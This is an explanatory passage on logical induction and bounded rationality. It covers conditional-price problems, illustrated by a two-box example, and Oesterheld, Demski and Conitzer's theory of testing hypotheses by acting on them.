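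The algorithm can still run on very small examples. PyPI's *Logical induction in Python*, a package meant to accompany a guide for programmers, implements it directly and is written for simplicity rather than speed. In its sample output, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 after the first update, while "the sky is blue | the sky is green" has a price of 0. If the vertical bar means "or", as it usually does in programming, these prices are incoherent because the second sentence follows from the first, but the criterion allows such incoherence on early days.

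Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can do this, but practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones use the same basic idea and often work well.

"Logical Induction" (2016) suggests an experiment that could use a narrow subject, a limited set of fast traders, and a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. Gradient descent improves a guess through many small adjustments instead of trying every combination. The paper leaves open whether such a program would learn logical patterns well. The theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it, because their proofs require every efficient trader to be in the market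 and the trading firm's profits to stay below a strict limit.

### Choosing what to think about

A logical inductor does not "think about what to think about", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture would look for related results and ignore most other sentences. A logical inductor can't do this, because its program prices whatever sentences the traders bet on, and Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to direct it towards a particular question.

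A logical inductor's self-knowledge is less useful than a person's because the inductor doesn't use it to decide what to work on. A person who knows she is only 60% sure of something can decide to investigate further, but a logical inductor that knows its price for Goldbach's conjecture is 60 cents doesn't spend more time on the conjecture as a result. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, in what they call a purely speculative idea, that a separate program could allocate the computing time and ask a partly trained inductor which mathematical facts are probably related.

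### When beliefs guide actions

To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them, and supposing that it takes any other contradicts facts that its theory can prove.

Mathematicians often reason from suppositions that turn out to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993 a mathematician could have explained what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. The theorem was proved the next year, and in classical logic anything follows from its negation, including 1 = 2, but the 1993 answer seems more sensible. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such suppositions before the deductive process rules them out, but no theorem guarantees this.

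This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent chooses every day between box A, which contains 50 cents, and box B, which contains $1. The agent doesn't know what is in B, and the deductive process hasn't established it either. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices and opens B only if the price of "I get $1 today", given "I open B today", is above 1/2. By the next day, the deductive process has proved which box the agent opened.

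Suppose the agent opens A every day. Every sentence "the agent opens B on day n" is then false, so the prices of these sentences approach 0. On some late day, "the agent opens B" might cost 0.1 cents and "the agent opens B and gets $1" might cost 0.01 cents. The conditional price of getting $1 given that the agent opens B is 0.01/0.1, or 10%, so the agent opens A again.

A trader that suspects B contains $1 could buy one share of "the agent opens B and gets $1" and sell a tenth of a share of "the agent opens B". This trade costs nothing, and the trader would gain 90 cents if the agent opened B and got $1. But the agent opens A, so both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing. The trader therefore can't correct the conditional price, however often it repeats the bet.

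If "the agent opens B" has a price of exactly 0, the conditional prices are even less useful, because the definition gives every sentence a conditional price of 1, including both "I get $1" and "I get nothing".

The agent has accurate beliefs about itself throughout. It predicts that it will open A, and it does. It may also know its own conditional prices very precisely. But it never opens B because it has a low opinion of B, so it never gets the evidence that would change its mind. As with sentences that make themselves true, the opposite belief would also have been accurate, because if the agent had expected $1 from B, it would have opened B and found $1.

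### Testing promises instead of imagining outcomes

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory of choice for agents that don't know all logical and mathematical facts. They argue that assuming agents know all these facts leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings can contain descriptions of the agent, as in any game where other players try to predict what a rational agent will do.

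The main requirement, roughly, is that an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. In the boxes example, one hypothesis might recommend B and predict a reward of at least 90 cents. An agent that meets the requirement eventually tests this hypothesis by choosing B, receives $1, and has a reason to follow it again. A hypothesis that predicts $2 from B would fail its tests.

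This avoids the problem with conditional prices because the agent judges each recommendation by the rewards it receives when it follows it. The agent doesn't have to work out what would have happened if it had taken an action that its theory proves it did not take.

An agent could keep testing a doubtful hypothesis forever by testing it on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is only six tests in the first million days. If the loss from each test never exceeds some fixed amount, the average loss per day from testing approaches 0.

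The requirement has the same weakness as the logical induction criterion, because "infinitely often" doesn't rule out a million days of bad choices. It also suits choices that keep coming up, since someone who faces a decision only once, or who might not survive a bad test, can't learn about her options by trying them repeatedly.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several agents of this kind can converge to when they interact. In game theory, folk theorems usually show that repeated play can lead to many different stable outcomes, as long as each player does at least as well as she could ensure on her own. Two such agents might therefore settle into cooperation or mutual defection, and we couldn't predict which from their rationality alone.
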